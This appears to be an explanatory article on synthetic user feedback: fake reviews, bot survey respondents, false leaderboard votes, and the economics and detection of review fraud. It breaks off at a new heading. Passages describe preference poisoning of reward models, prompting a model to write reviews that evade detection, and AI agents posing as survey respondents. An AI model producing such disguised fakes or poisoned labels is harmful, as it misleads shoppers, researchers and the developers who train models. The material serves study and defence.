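# Synthetic user feedback and the measurement of AI products and safety tools

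## What is synthetic user feedback, and why does it distort measurements?

Synthetic user feedback is any review, rating, vote, survey answer, complaint or preference label that software wholly or partly produces but that recipients take for a person's own judgment. Companies that build AI products, customers who buy them and agencies that regulate them all rely on what users say. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can now produce synthetic feedback for very little money.

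A developer has two versions of a writing assistant and plans to ship whichever one users rate higher, on a scale of one to five stars. Version B, the newer one, is in a test programme that pays a small reward for each rating. Version A averages 3.90 and version B averages 3.92, so the developer ships B. But one in ten of B's ratings came from scripts that gave five stars every time to collect the reward. The people who had used B gave it an average of 3.80, so the developer shipped the version that users liked less.

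The scripts are invented, but developers do use feedback from users to choose between versions of a product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a candidate version of ChatGPT to a small number of users before launch and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers and their usage patterns.

### Where feedback comes from and who acts on it

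| Channel | What one item records | Who decides what from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Stars and a text about a product | Buyers choose a product; platforms decide how prominently to show it |
| Surveys | Answers to set questions | Researchers estimate public opinion; companies decide what to build |
| Preference labels | Which of two or more model answers a rater preferred | Developers train models |
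| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on a single answer | Developers compare versions, and sometimes train on the clicks |
| Leaderboard votes | The winner of a match between two models | Buyers and journalists judge which model is best; AI labs pick a version to release |
| Usage counts | Sessions, downloads, return visits | Developers keep or drop a feature; investors judge growth |
| Complaints | A reported fault or harm | Safety teams and regulators decide what to investigate |

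Several of these people can end up seeing the same item. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before learning which models they were. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the count had passed 10 million and Arena was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling analytics drawn from its users to AI labs and other businesses. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that their votes shape the public rankings and that the site passes some of their feedback to model developers.

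Labs also use Arena to choose between unreleased versions of their own models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets a provider test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. A false vote on Arena could therefore affect a buyer's choice, a training set and a release decision.

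### Who wrote it, and who meant it

Worries about fake feedback tend to run two questions together. Did a machine write the words? Did a person hold the opinion?

AI-assisted feedback expresses a person's real opinion in machine-written words, as when a customer who waited three weeks for a parcel asks a chatbot to put the complaint into decent English. Some non-native English speakers write reviews this way, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, and Amazon and Trustpilot both said they would allow it. Yelp is stricter. The company says its guidelines require reviewers to write their own copy, according to the *Manila Bulletin*'s printing of the same story (2024). In effect, the platforms disagree about whether their rules should address whose opinion a review expresses or who wrote its words.

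Fabricated feedback reports an experience or opinion that nobody had. A model may have written it, or a person paid per review may have typed it, in which case it is false but not synthetic. Software that detects machine-written text can therefore tell us at best whether a model wrote the feedback, not whether the feedback is fabricated. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* that neither people nor machines could tell fake product reviews from real ones.

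An autonomous respondent is an AI agent that does the whole job, from opening a survey or rating form to submitting it, with no person answering anything. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. Its answers count as fabricated, since nobody held them. It gets a name of its own because the person has dropped out of the process altogether, and one operator can run many copies. A person who pastes a chatbot's text into a single comment box poses a much smaller problem, and a survey researcher who counts both as "AI contamination" learns little from the total. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a complaint of this kind about Westwood's work and two later papers, which they say overstate the danger and lump distinct risks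 together. (One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it. The point about lumping holds up regardless.)

Openly simulated users differ from synthetic feedback in the sense used here because people reading the results know that the answers are simulated, though the simulation may be poor. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas to test how accurately it could recover public opinion. *Beyond WEIRD* compared human and simulated participants on questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation. Developers also train models on preference labels produced by other models, and openly call them synthetic data. The same answers would become synthetic feedback if someone put them in a file marked as human responses.

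### Why more data does not help

Call the synthetic fraction of a body of feedback its contamination share, ε. If the genuine ratings average μh and the synthetic ones average μs, then

observed mean = (1 − ε)μh + εμs

and the bias, the gap between that figure and the genuine average, is ε(μs − μh). For version B of the writing assistant the observed mean is 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.92, and the bias is 0.1 × (5 − 3.8) = 0.12 stars.

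The bias does not depend on the number of ratings, but the standard error does. The standard error measures how far an average typically strays by chance, depending on who happened to answer, and it equals the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.47 for 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. With that spread, the standard error is about 0.046 for 1,000 ratings and 0.0046 for 100,000. The bias is 0.12 in both cases, which is 2.6 standard errors for the developer with 1,000 ratings and 26 for the one with 100,000.

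A much smaller sample of honest ratings would estimate the mean as accurately as the contaminated data. The average squared error of a mean is the squared bias plus the squared standard error. With 100,000 contaminated ratings, this is just over 0.0144, nearly all of it from bias. A random sample of about 150 honest ratings has the same average squared error. Collecting more contaminated ratings narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the bias.

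Statisticians call this the big data paradox, and they have found it in surveys of real people. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two COVID-19 surveys, one that the Delphi Group ran with Facebook and one from the US Census Bureau, each with more than 10,000 respondents. The Facebook survey's confidence intervals were so narrow and so badly centred that they had essentially no chance of coming near the truth. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same pattern in a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, where states with bigger samples had bigger errors in predicting Donald Trump's vote share. In both cases the wrong mix of people answered, and that kind of error does not average out, whether the overrepresented group is people eager to be vaccinated or bots.

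Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), of the Delphi Group, objected in *Big data, big problems* that this way of scoring a survey fits only one goal, estimating the level of something in a population, and that their own survey served its purpose well. The objection is fair, but a product team that applies it to ratings and tracks only the trend can trust that trend only while the contamination stays constant. If the synthetic share of B's ratings grows from 5% to 10% over a month, the average rises by 0.06 stars even though the product has not changed.

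Comparisons between products have the same weakness. If the same kind of fakes had made up an equal share ε of each product's ratings, A would still have ranked above B, with the gap between them multiplied by 1 − ε. B won because only B had fakes. Its true average was 0.1 stars below A's, and each percentage point of five-star fakes raised it by 0.012 stars, so any share above 8.3% put B ahead. With 1,000 ratings for each product, a careful developer would have called B's 0.02-star lead a tie. If each had 100,000 ratings, the same lead would be three standard errors wide and pass the usual significance tests, so the developer would be more confident in the wrong answer.

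Lowering A's average would have taken a smaller share of fake ratings than raising B's. A one-star fake is 2.9 stars below A's average, while a five-star fake is only 1.2 above B's, so the order would also have flipped if fake one-star ratings made up about 3.5% of A's ratings. The gap between the two effects grows as a product's genuine average rises. At Trustpilot's mean of 4.18, a one-star fake moves the average nearly four times as far as a five-star fake does.

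The size of ε in practice is mostly unknown, and the 10% above is a round number. Trustpilot reports flagging roughly 6% of submitted unverified reviews as fake, according to Lerman and colleagues, but that figure excludes any fakes it missed. About 60% of the reviews in their data were verified, meaning Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience, which makes fabrication harder.

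The bias depends on the gap between μs and μh as well as on ε. Reviews that people wrote with a chatbot's help count towards ε, but their star ratings are sincere, so μs stays close to μh and the average barely moves. A platform could therefore be full of machine-written prose and still have honest ratings. The same arithmetic applies to hand-typed fakes, which could be a serious problem even on a platform with no machine-written prose. Also, μh is the average only among people who chose to rate, who may differ from those who didn't.

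### Preference data, reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Much of the feedback on AI models comes as comparisons instead of star ratings. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for Arena because thousands of strangers will not share a grading standard, but each can say which of two answers is better. Each recorded choice is a piece of preference data, made up of a prompt, two or more answers, and the one the rater preferred. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every answer may be wrong, in which case the label only marks the least bad one.

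Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Lambert's book covers, uses these records in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how much people would like the answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and the training procedure adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI has also used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal.

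To turn wins and losses into scores, both leaderboards and reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength, say a and b, and sets

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every strength doesn't change these chances. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. Unlike a plain tally of wins, this accounts for how strong each opponent was. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) mentions that the World Chess Federation uses the model to rank players. Leaderboards often convert the strengths to Elo points, the unit used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

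False votes affect a model's rating as much as honest ones. Suppose model B beats model A in 48% of honest votes, which puts it about 14 Elo points behind. If 5% of all votes in that pairing are false votes for B, its observed win rate is 0.95 × 48% + 5% = 50.6%, which puts it 4 Elo points ahead. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, usually more. At 1,000 votes, the standard error on a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, already smaller than the 2.6-point bias.

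The distortion from false votes differs from the one Singh and colleagues describe, in which a lab tests many variants and publishes the luckiest. Arena replied that this boost is around 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. That reasoning is sound for luck, because a variant's early luck doesn't carry over to new votes. But if the new votes contain the same share of false votes as the old ones, the resulting error does not shrink.

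A reward model learns from the same formula, but it computes a score for each answer from its text, whereas a leaderboard has one strength for each model. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, so the penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Careless labels scattered at random mostly make it learn the right preference a little too weakly. For example, if people prefer one kind of answer 80% of the time and a tenth of the labels are coin flips, the data will show 77%. Labels that all lean one way do more harm. Someone who keeps inserting false preferences for answers that praise a certain brand, which is called preference poisoning, can teach the reward model to score such praise highly. The language model is then trained to increase that score.

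## Why do firms fake feedback, and what harm did it do before language models?

In a real market, the contamination share depends on how many fakes somebody finds worth paying for. A firm that is willing to cheat will keep adding fake reviews for as long as the next one brings in more than it costs, so it stops where

extra profit from one more fake = text + account + (added chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

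"Text" is what the firm pays for the writing. "Account" covers the login that posts the review and, on some sites, a purchase made with it. Each additional fake usually adds less profit, because the hundredth five-star review raises an average rating far less than the tenth.

### The price of a fake review

Economists know most about the cost of fake reviews on Amazon. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2020), in a draft of *The Market for Fake Reviews*, described private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. In 2019 they found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with some 16,000 members each. A seller posts a photo of the product, and a group member finds it on Amazon, buys it, leaves a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, $6.24 on average. Because the reviewer bought the item, Amazon marks the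 review as a verified purchase, so verification makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

The seller recovers much of the refund as sales revenue. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) calculated in *Misinformation and Mistrust* that the seller's net cost is the cost of making one unit plus about 25% of the price, which covers Amazon's commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee.

Some sellers recover the cost of a fake review much faster than others. In a talk at the US Federal Trade Commission, *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023) compared two products that both sell for $25, one of which costs $15 to make and the other $20. At an Amazon commission of 8%, a fake review for the product that costs $15 to make costs the seller about $19. Each honest sale earns $8, so 2.4 extra sales cover the cost. For the other product, a fake review costs about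 $24 and an honest sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Gandhi and Hollenbeck treat the product that is cheaper to make as the worse one, which is often but not always true.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a fake one-star review of a rival moves an average rating further than a fake five-star review of one's own product. But Gandhi and colleagues estimate that on Amazon such attacks are far less profitable than self-praise. The attacker has to pay the rival's full price, and other competitors gain some of the customers the review drives away.

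Language models cut the cost of text to almost nothing. This barely lowers the cost of a fake review on Amazon, where the money goes on the product, tax and fees, and most reviewers wrote the text for no extra pay. The saving matters more on sites where anyone can post without buying. Even there, a firm still needs accounts that the platform trusts and faces the same penalty if it gets caught. A language model might reduce the chance of getting caught, because a seller who generates reviews alone needs no accomplices. A seller who recruits reviewers in a Facebook group advertises the fraud to thousands of strangers, including, in this case, the economists' research assistants. The lower chance of getting caught is an inference that nobody in these studies measured.

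Language models may also make cheap fakes more profitable. In an experiment for the British government with 4,900 online shoppers, Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023) reported that well-written fakes made people 3.1% more likely to buy a product, while badly written ones made them 5.3% less likely. A firm that hired the cheapest writers therefore risked driving customers away, but fluent text now costs no more than clumsy text. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that model-written summaries of reviews lean towards the sentiments of the fakes, so faking could become more profitable still on platforms that show shoppers such summaries.

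### Could fakes be harmless?

In theory, fake feedback need not mislead anybody. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) models firms that can pay to post anonymous praise of themselves. In the model, ratings become more informative than they would be without fakes if better firms post more of them, and less informative if worse firms do.

Suppose honest reviews would give a good product 4.0 stars and a poor one 3.0. The good firm's fake reviews add 0.6 stars and the poor firm's add 0.2, so shoppers see 4.6 and 3.2. Shoppers who expect some padding can tell the products apart more easily, because the gap has grown from 1.0 to 1.4 while honest ratings vary no more than before. If the poor firm's fakes added 0.6 and the good firm's added 0.2, shoppers would see 4.2 and 3.6, a gap of only 0.6.

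Which case arises depends on whether one more fake review is worth more to a better firm, which economists call supermodularity. He and colleagues give two reasons why it might be. Search results favour top-rated products, so an extra tenth of a star could bring more new sales to a product that already scores well. A good product also has more to gain from being noticed, since people who try it come back or tell their friends, so a fake review works like an advertisement for it.

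Dellarocas found that when honest opinions are precise enough, all firms and society as a whole would be better off if nobody could manipulate feedback. But he described firms as caught in a "rat race", in which a firm that stops alone does worse because readers assume its feedback is inflated and discount it anyway.

The favorable result also assumes that better firms fake more and that readers know roughly how much to discount what they read. *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) presents a rival model in which firms spend more on promoting their inferior products. In Knapp's model, from *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, some readers don't know that fakes exist, so the fakes blend in with real reviews and persuade people. Theory can support either conclusion, so settling the question requires data on which firms fake feedback.

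### Who cheats?

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) studied faking without having to decide whether any particular review was fake. In October 2011 they collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in US cities from TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia took reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A plain comparison of the two sites would mislead, because hotels averaged 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, so the researchers tested whether the difference between the sites changed with a hotel's incentive to cheat.

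Researchers studying hotel reviews expected small, independent owners to cheat the most. A fake review helps a single hotel, but if the owner is caught, the scandal can spread to all of its hotels, and one company in the data owned 41. When TripAdvisor discovered that an executive at one of Ireland's Lynch hotels had solicited reviews, it also removed reviews from the group's other hotels.

An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to one of these independents had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no neighbours. The average hotel had 120 reviews on the site, so six one-star reviews would lower its score by about 0.13 stars, and seven five-star reviews would raise it by a little under 0.1.

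If TripAdvisor attracts people who like small hotels, some of those extra positive reviews were sincere, but that would not easily explain why the neighbours did worse. So the study is good evidence that firms respond to how much they could lose by getting caught. It does little to answer Dellarocas's question, because an independent hotel isn't necessarily a bad one.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, came closer to answering that question by studying restaurant reviews on Yelp. Their proxy for fraud was the reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains cheated less. Restaurants facing more competition were more likely to receive fake negative reviews, which matches the hotel results.

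The filter can be wrong, and it might be biased against the kinds of reviewers who visit new restaurants. But Luca and Zervas found support for the same findings in data on businesses that Yelp had caught buying reviews in a sting. The finding on bad reviews counts against the idea that better firms fake more. The finding on few reviews is ambiguous, because a good restaurant that has just opened also has few reviews.

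The Amazon study observed review buying directly instead of relying on a proxy. Research assistants monitored the Facebook groups and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews, and the economists then tracked those products on Amazon. In the 2020 draft, the average rating rose by 0.08 stars once buying began, and the weekly number of new reviews roughly doubled. The rating returned to its old level within two to four weeks, although sales rank stayed better for longer. Amazon eventually deleted about a third of these products' reviews, but with an average delay of more than 100 days, after sellers had already benefited.

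A rise in sales after a seller starts buying reviews might have another cause, such as an advertising campaign in the same week. To separate the effect of the reviews from other causes, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy. They concluded that rating manipulation has a large effect on sales.

He and colleagues also found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. If good products had been using fake reviews as advertising, honest buyers should have kept the ratings up. Both changes were especially large for young products, the ones whose fake reviews the advertising theory would justify. They concluded that mostly low-quality products manipulate their ratings.

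Some of that drop is mechanical. If half of a product's new reviews are five-star fakes and the fakes stop, the share of one-star reviews doubles even though honest buyers feel the same as before. Gandhi and colleagues attempted a cleaner test on the same products by removing the fakes and looking at what honest buyers thought. They labelled a reviewer as fake if that person had given five stars to several products that appeared to be buying reviews. On average, such reviewers wrote 47% of a manipulated product's five-star reviews, and removing them lowered its rating by 0.7 stars. The researchers then estimated that an honest reviewer had a 41% chance of being happy enough to give five stars to a product that bought reviews, compared with 64% for one that didn't.

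The labels are imperfect, and a sincere five-star review from a habitual faker would make a manipulator look worse than it is. But the difference is large and in the same direction as the Yelp results. On Amazon, at least, sellers of worse products fake more reviews. In Dellarocas's model, fake reviews make ratings less informative under that condition.

His other case does occur when payment doesn't depend on praise. Gandhi and colleagues cite work by Li, Tadelis and Zhou on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, where high-quality sellers chose to join a scheme that rewards customers for reviewing, and the market worked better as a result. Gandhi and Hollenbeck explain how such schemes differ from the Facebook trade. The review discloses the reward, and the customer gets the same amount for one star as for five, so a seller with a bad product would be paying for bad reviews.

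### What shoppers lose

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues built an imitation of Amazon for *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023) and had 10,000 people in the United Kingdom shop on it. Each person chose among five products of one type (dash-cams, headphones or cordless vacuum cleaners), all at the same price. Which?, the British consumer group that funded the study, had rated one of the five a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but the shoppers didn't see those ratings. They had a chance of winning the product they picked, which gave them a reason to choose well.

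With honest reviews, about one shopper in ten picked the Don't Buy product. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about 6 more, to over a fifth. To estimate the loss in dollars, the researchers gave accurate information to a separate group of 1,000 people and measured what they would pay for each product. The inflated ratings and fake reviews together cost shoppers about $0.12 for every dollar spent.

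People who shopped online more often lost more, so experience didn't protect them, but distrust partly did. Shoppers who said they didn't trust reviews lost $0.08 per dollar, compared with $0.13 for those who did. A banner warning that some reviews were false, with tips for spotting them, reduced the harm by 44%. Alma Economics tested a notice saying that the platform had taken steps to moderate misleading content, but it had no effect on what people bought. That may be because the notice reassured shoppers instead of warning them.

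The two experiments had different results on whether badly written fakes mislead people less. In the one by Akesson's team, sloppy fakes, in which a reviewer might admit to having been paid, misled people about as much as polished ones. Shoppers shown the sloppy fakes were less likely to say they had read the reviews, and they also saw inflated star ratings, whereas the British government's study tested text alone. Fluent text may therefore matter less when a fake review also comes with five stars.

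The $0.12 figure measures harm in an experiment designed to produce it. Akesson's team gave the fake reviews to the worst product on the page, so the experiment could not have found that fakes help good products get noticed. Prices were also fixed. In a real market, sellers who buy fake reviews can charge more, their honest rivals may have to charge less, and shoppers who have heard about fake reviews trust every rating less.

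### Misinformation or mistrust?

Gandhi and colleagues tried to account for all of this on Amazon by separating two kinds of harm. Fakes cause misinformation by making a bad product look good, and they cause mistrust because shoppers who know that fakes are around doubt honest ratings as well.

They began with how a shopper reads a rating. Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer gives a product five stars, and θ the share of its reviews that are fake. The chance that any one review is positive is then

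θ + (1 − θ)q

which is the contamination formula from earlier with every fake set to five stars. A manipulator of average quality, with q = 0.41, that fakes 38% of its reviews will show 63% positive. The average honest product earns 64%, so the two look almost the same.

A wary shopper who sees a rating R forms an estimate of quality that blends two possibilities:

expected quality = P(fake) × (quality if the seller bought reviews) + (1 − P(fake)) × R

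To measure shoppers' P(fake), the economists showed 401 people Amazon product pages and asked how likely it was that each product's seller had bought reviews. These shoppers knew that fakes were common but could barely tell which products had them. Their average answer was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without. A smaller group could also read the reviews, but those who did were no better at telling the products apart, with averages of 35.2% and 34.8% respectively.

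The survey paid people for accuracy, but its payment rule didn't always reward truthful answers. Someone who answered x% got x cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if it hadn't. Under that rule, a person who thinks the chance is 40% does best on average by answering zero (60 cents, against 52 for the truthful answer). The average answers may therefore misstate how suspicious people are, and the estimate of mistrust depends on them. When asked directly, without that payment rule, people guessed that 31% of Amazon products had bought reviews, compared with 19% in the economists' data.

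The last step was to use weekly sales to estimate how demand responds to price and perceived quality, and then to simulate the market with and without each problem, letting sellers reset their prices.

| Simulated market | Change in consumer welfare, prices fixed | Change in consumer welfare, sellers reset prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes exist, shoppers trust ratings (misinformation only) | −0.73% | −0.79% |
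| No fakes, shoppers still suspicious (mistrust only) | −0.04% | +0.15% |
| Fakes exist, shoppers suspicious (both) | −0.78% | −0.68% |

At fixed prices, misinformation does about 17 times as much damage as mistrust, because misled shoppers buy products that are much worse than they look, while suspicious shoppers usually end up with something nearly as good. When sellers can change their prices, mistrust even helps consumers slightly, because a seller that can't stand out with a high rating has to compete on price. In the newer version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) say more cautiously that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

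Total losses in the 2024 simulation are roughly 0.6 cents per dollar of sales, about a twentieth of what Akesson's team measured. The team's experiment showed every shopper a poor product with many fake reviews, which is unlike most real shopping trips. Honest sellers may be harmed more than the average customer. *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the 2025 version, reports that sellers who buy reviews sell 27.2% more units because of the fakes, while honest sellers sell 4.4% fewer. The model doesn't explain which sellers decide to cheat, and it leaves out any good newcomers that got their start by buying reviews, so the advertising argument could still be right about some products.

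It is less clear whether Amazon benefits from fake reviews. The 2024 draft concluded that the company would lose a little revenue if fakes and mistrust both disappeared, but the 2025 version says that fakes ultimately harm the platform. Both the draft and UCLA Anderson Review's later summary describe removing fakes without telling shoppers as the worst policy for Amazon's short-run revenue. The fakes stop generating sales, while shoppers remain as suspicious as before. In the draft's simulation, this costs Amazon about 0.8% of its revenue.

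Osborne (2026) writes in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The bureau has made no finding against the company. Osborne also writes that Facebook groups still trade in paid reviews, as do specialised websites that coordinate people or bots to post them.

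## Can machine-written reviews be detected?

Clumsy or copied text used to be the easiest sign of a fake review, but language models have removed that clue. Review sites can still look for statistical traces in the wording, or check who posted the review, when, and from which device. Survey companies and firms that hire annotators can also include questions that a bot or a careless worker is likely to get wrong, but review sites can't do this because reviews are already written when they receive them.

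### How text detectors work

Many detectors are trained classifiers. A developer gathers texts by people and texts by language models, labels them, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. Researchers often start with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that already captures much of grammar and meaning. The network gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses a cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written. Raising the cut-off reduces the number of human texts wrongly flagged, but more machine-written texts go undetected.

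The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. Two of them, Pangram and Originality.ai, are trained classifiers. Pangram's developers use "hard-negative mining", in which they find human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on them.

Other detectors test how predictable a text is. A language model gives every word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarises those probabilities:

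perplexity = e^(−average log probability per word)

A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance, and 50 if it gave every word a one-in-fifty chance. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. GPTZero, the other detector in Epoch AI's test, combines perplexity with "burstiness", which measures how much predictability varies across a text.

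Short reviews are hard for both classifiers and predictability tests because each word provides only a little evidence. "Great pan, works well" is predictable no matter who wrote it. If each word is an independent clue, the gap between typical human and machine scores, relative to the noise, grows with the square root of the number of words. A test that gets 2% of 500-word texts wrong would then get about 31% of 30-word texts wrong. Meng and colleagues found an average length of 30 words in a sample of 1,000 Amazon home and kitchen reviews.

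AI companies could also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. But Meng and colleagues point out that current watermarks don't work on texts as short as reviews, and a faker can always use a model that has none.

### What people and chatbots can tell from the text

Meng and colleagues tried to make fake reviews that were hard to spot. They studied how real Amazon reviewers write, then gave OpenAI's o1 model instructions based on their findings, along with details of real products. The instructions asked for varied lengths, a casual tone, occasional capitals for emphasis and about five mistakes for every ten reviews, with more of the mistakes in two-star and three-star reviews. They then mixed 25 of the resulting reviews with 25 real ones.

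Researchers asked 288 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and to judge whether each of 50 reviews was real or machine-written. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would achieve. They labelled about two-thirds of the reviews real, and did so at about the same rate for real and machine-written ones. More confident participants were no more accurate.

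The more stars a review had, the more likely people were to call it fake, so they caught more of the positive fakes but also rejected more of the positive real reviews. They missed more of the negative fakes, which usually change an average rating more than positive fakes do.

The researchers then put the same 50 reviews to seven chatbots, three times each. None scored above 50%.

| Judge | Real reviews judged real | Fake reviews judged fake |
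|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 100% | 1% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84% | 9% |
| Gemma-3 | 80% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% |

Six of the seven chatbots leaned heavily towards judging reviews real. The o1 model had written the fake reviews, but it identified them as fake in only one of 75 attempts. The exception, DeepSeek-R1, flagged real reviews about twice as often as fake ones. The chatbots also tended to judge long reviews real, and a faker can make reviews longer with no extra effort.

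This is a small test, with 25 fakes from one model and one set of instructions. The chatbots date from early 2025 and had no training for the task. Meng and colleagues asked them for an opinion and did not try a purpose-built detector.

### Classifiers that are almost never wrong

Detectors trained for the task can identify machine-written reviews almost perfectly. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) had six language models write about 78,000 reviews of businesses and services, then trained RoBERTa to distinguish them from human-written Google reviews. On reviews held back from training, the detector reached an F1 score of 99.98%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reviews that are machine-written, with recall, the share of machine-written reviews that the detector flags.

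The human reviews all predated 2018. Schäfer and colleagues summarised human reviews in a sentence or two and asked a model to write a new review from each summary, using one of 50 prompts and one of 117 tones. They had some of the machine-written reviews reworded, and for others they asked the model to add spelling mistakes and sound more human. The classifier still detected the altered reviews, having been trained on thousands of examples of each kind of change.

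They then tested the classifier on RAID, an outside benchmark of human and machine text. Its F1 score fell to 41% on film reviews, 36% on news and 30% on Reddit posts. For comparison, a detector that labelled all the Google reviews machine-written scored 34%.

The classifier was trained on reviews by six models, but it also scored above 99% on reviews by three models that were not in its training data, including reviews of only 20 to 100 words, and did as well on reviews of health apps. These tests used the same prompts as the training data, and Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the prompts left traces of their own in the reviews. The machine reviews also averaged about 42 more distinct words and 21 more punctuation marks than the human ones, so even a simple count would have separated many of them.

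The fall on RAID overstates the problem in one respect, because much of the benchmark comes from older models. The classifier caught every film review by ChatGPT and GPT-4 and missed most of those by GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and which few fraudsters would choose today. (Some of the paper's subgroup scores are close to 50%, and Schäfer and colleagues take this to mean that the detector missed half of those texts. More likely it is an artefact of averaging. In a group made up only of machine text, a single mistake gives the absent human class a score of zero, which halves the average.)

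The results of Meng's team and Schäfer's team are therefore compatible. A chatbot that sees one short, carefully disguised review has little evidence to work with, while a classifier with tens of thousands of labelled examples can learn the traces left by a particular method of making fakes. The classifier's score on new fakes depends on whether they were made in a similar way. Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, likewise write that detectors trained on a few subjects or a few models generalise poorly.

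Training a detector on more varied text helps. When Schäfer and colleagues trained one detector on both their own reviews and RAID, it scored above 95% on all four collections. Companies that sell detectors presumably train on far more varied text, and their products do well on texts that outsiders choose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four leading models write a counterpart to each. On Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, Pangram missed at most 0.5% of the machine versions and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews. GPTZero missed between 0.5% and 5% of the machine versions, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the human reviews.

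Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. Pangram missed up to 1.5% of the machine-written Amazon reviews of this length and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human ones, while GPTZero missed up to 13% and wrongly flagged 3%. These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off using the same texts on which they scored it, and they had only 160 human passages this short across all genres.

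They also tested a free detector built on RoBERTa, the same base model that Schäfer's team used. Its developers had trained it on GPT-2's output. At a cut-off of 0.5, it classified 95% of the human-written passages as machine-written.

The title of Meng's paper goes too far in calling fake reviews "indistinguishable" to machines. We don't know whether a commercial detector would catch those 25 fakes. Jabarian and Imas asked their models for plain rewrites, with no deliberate mistakes.

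### Disguised text and wrongly accused writers

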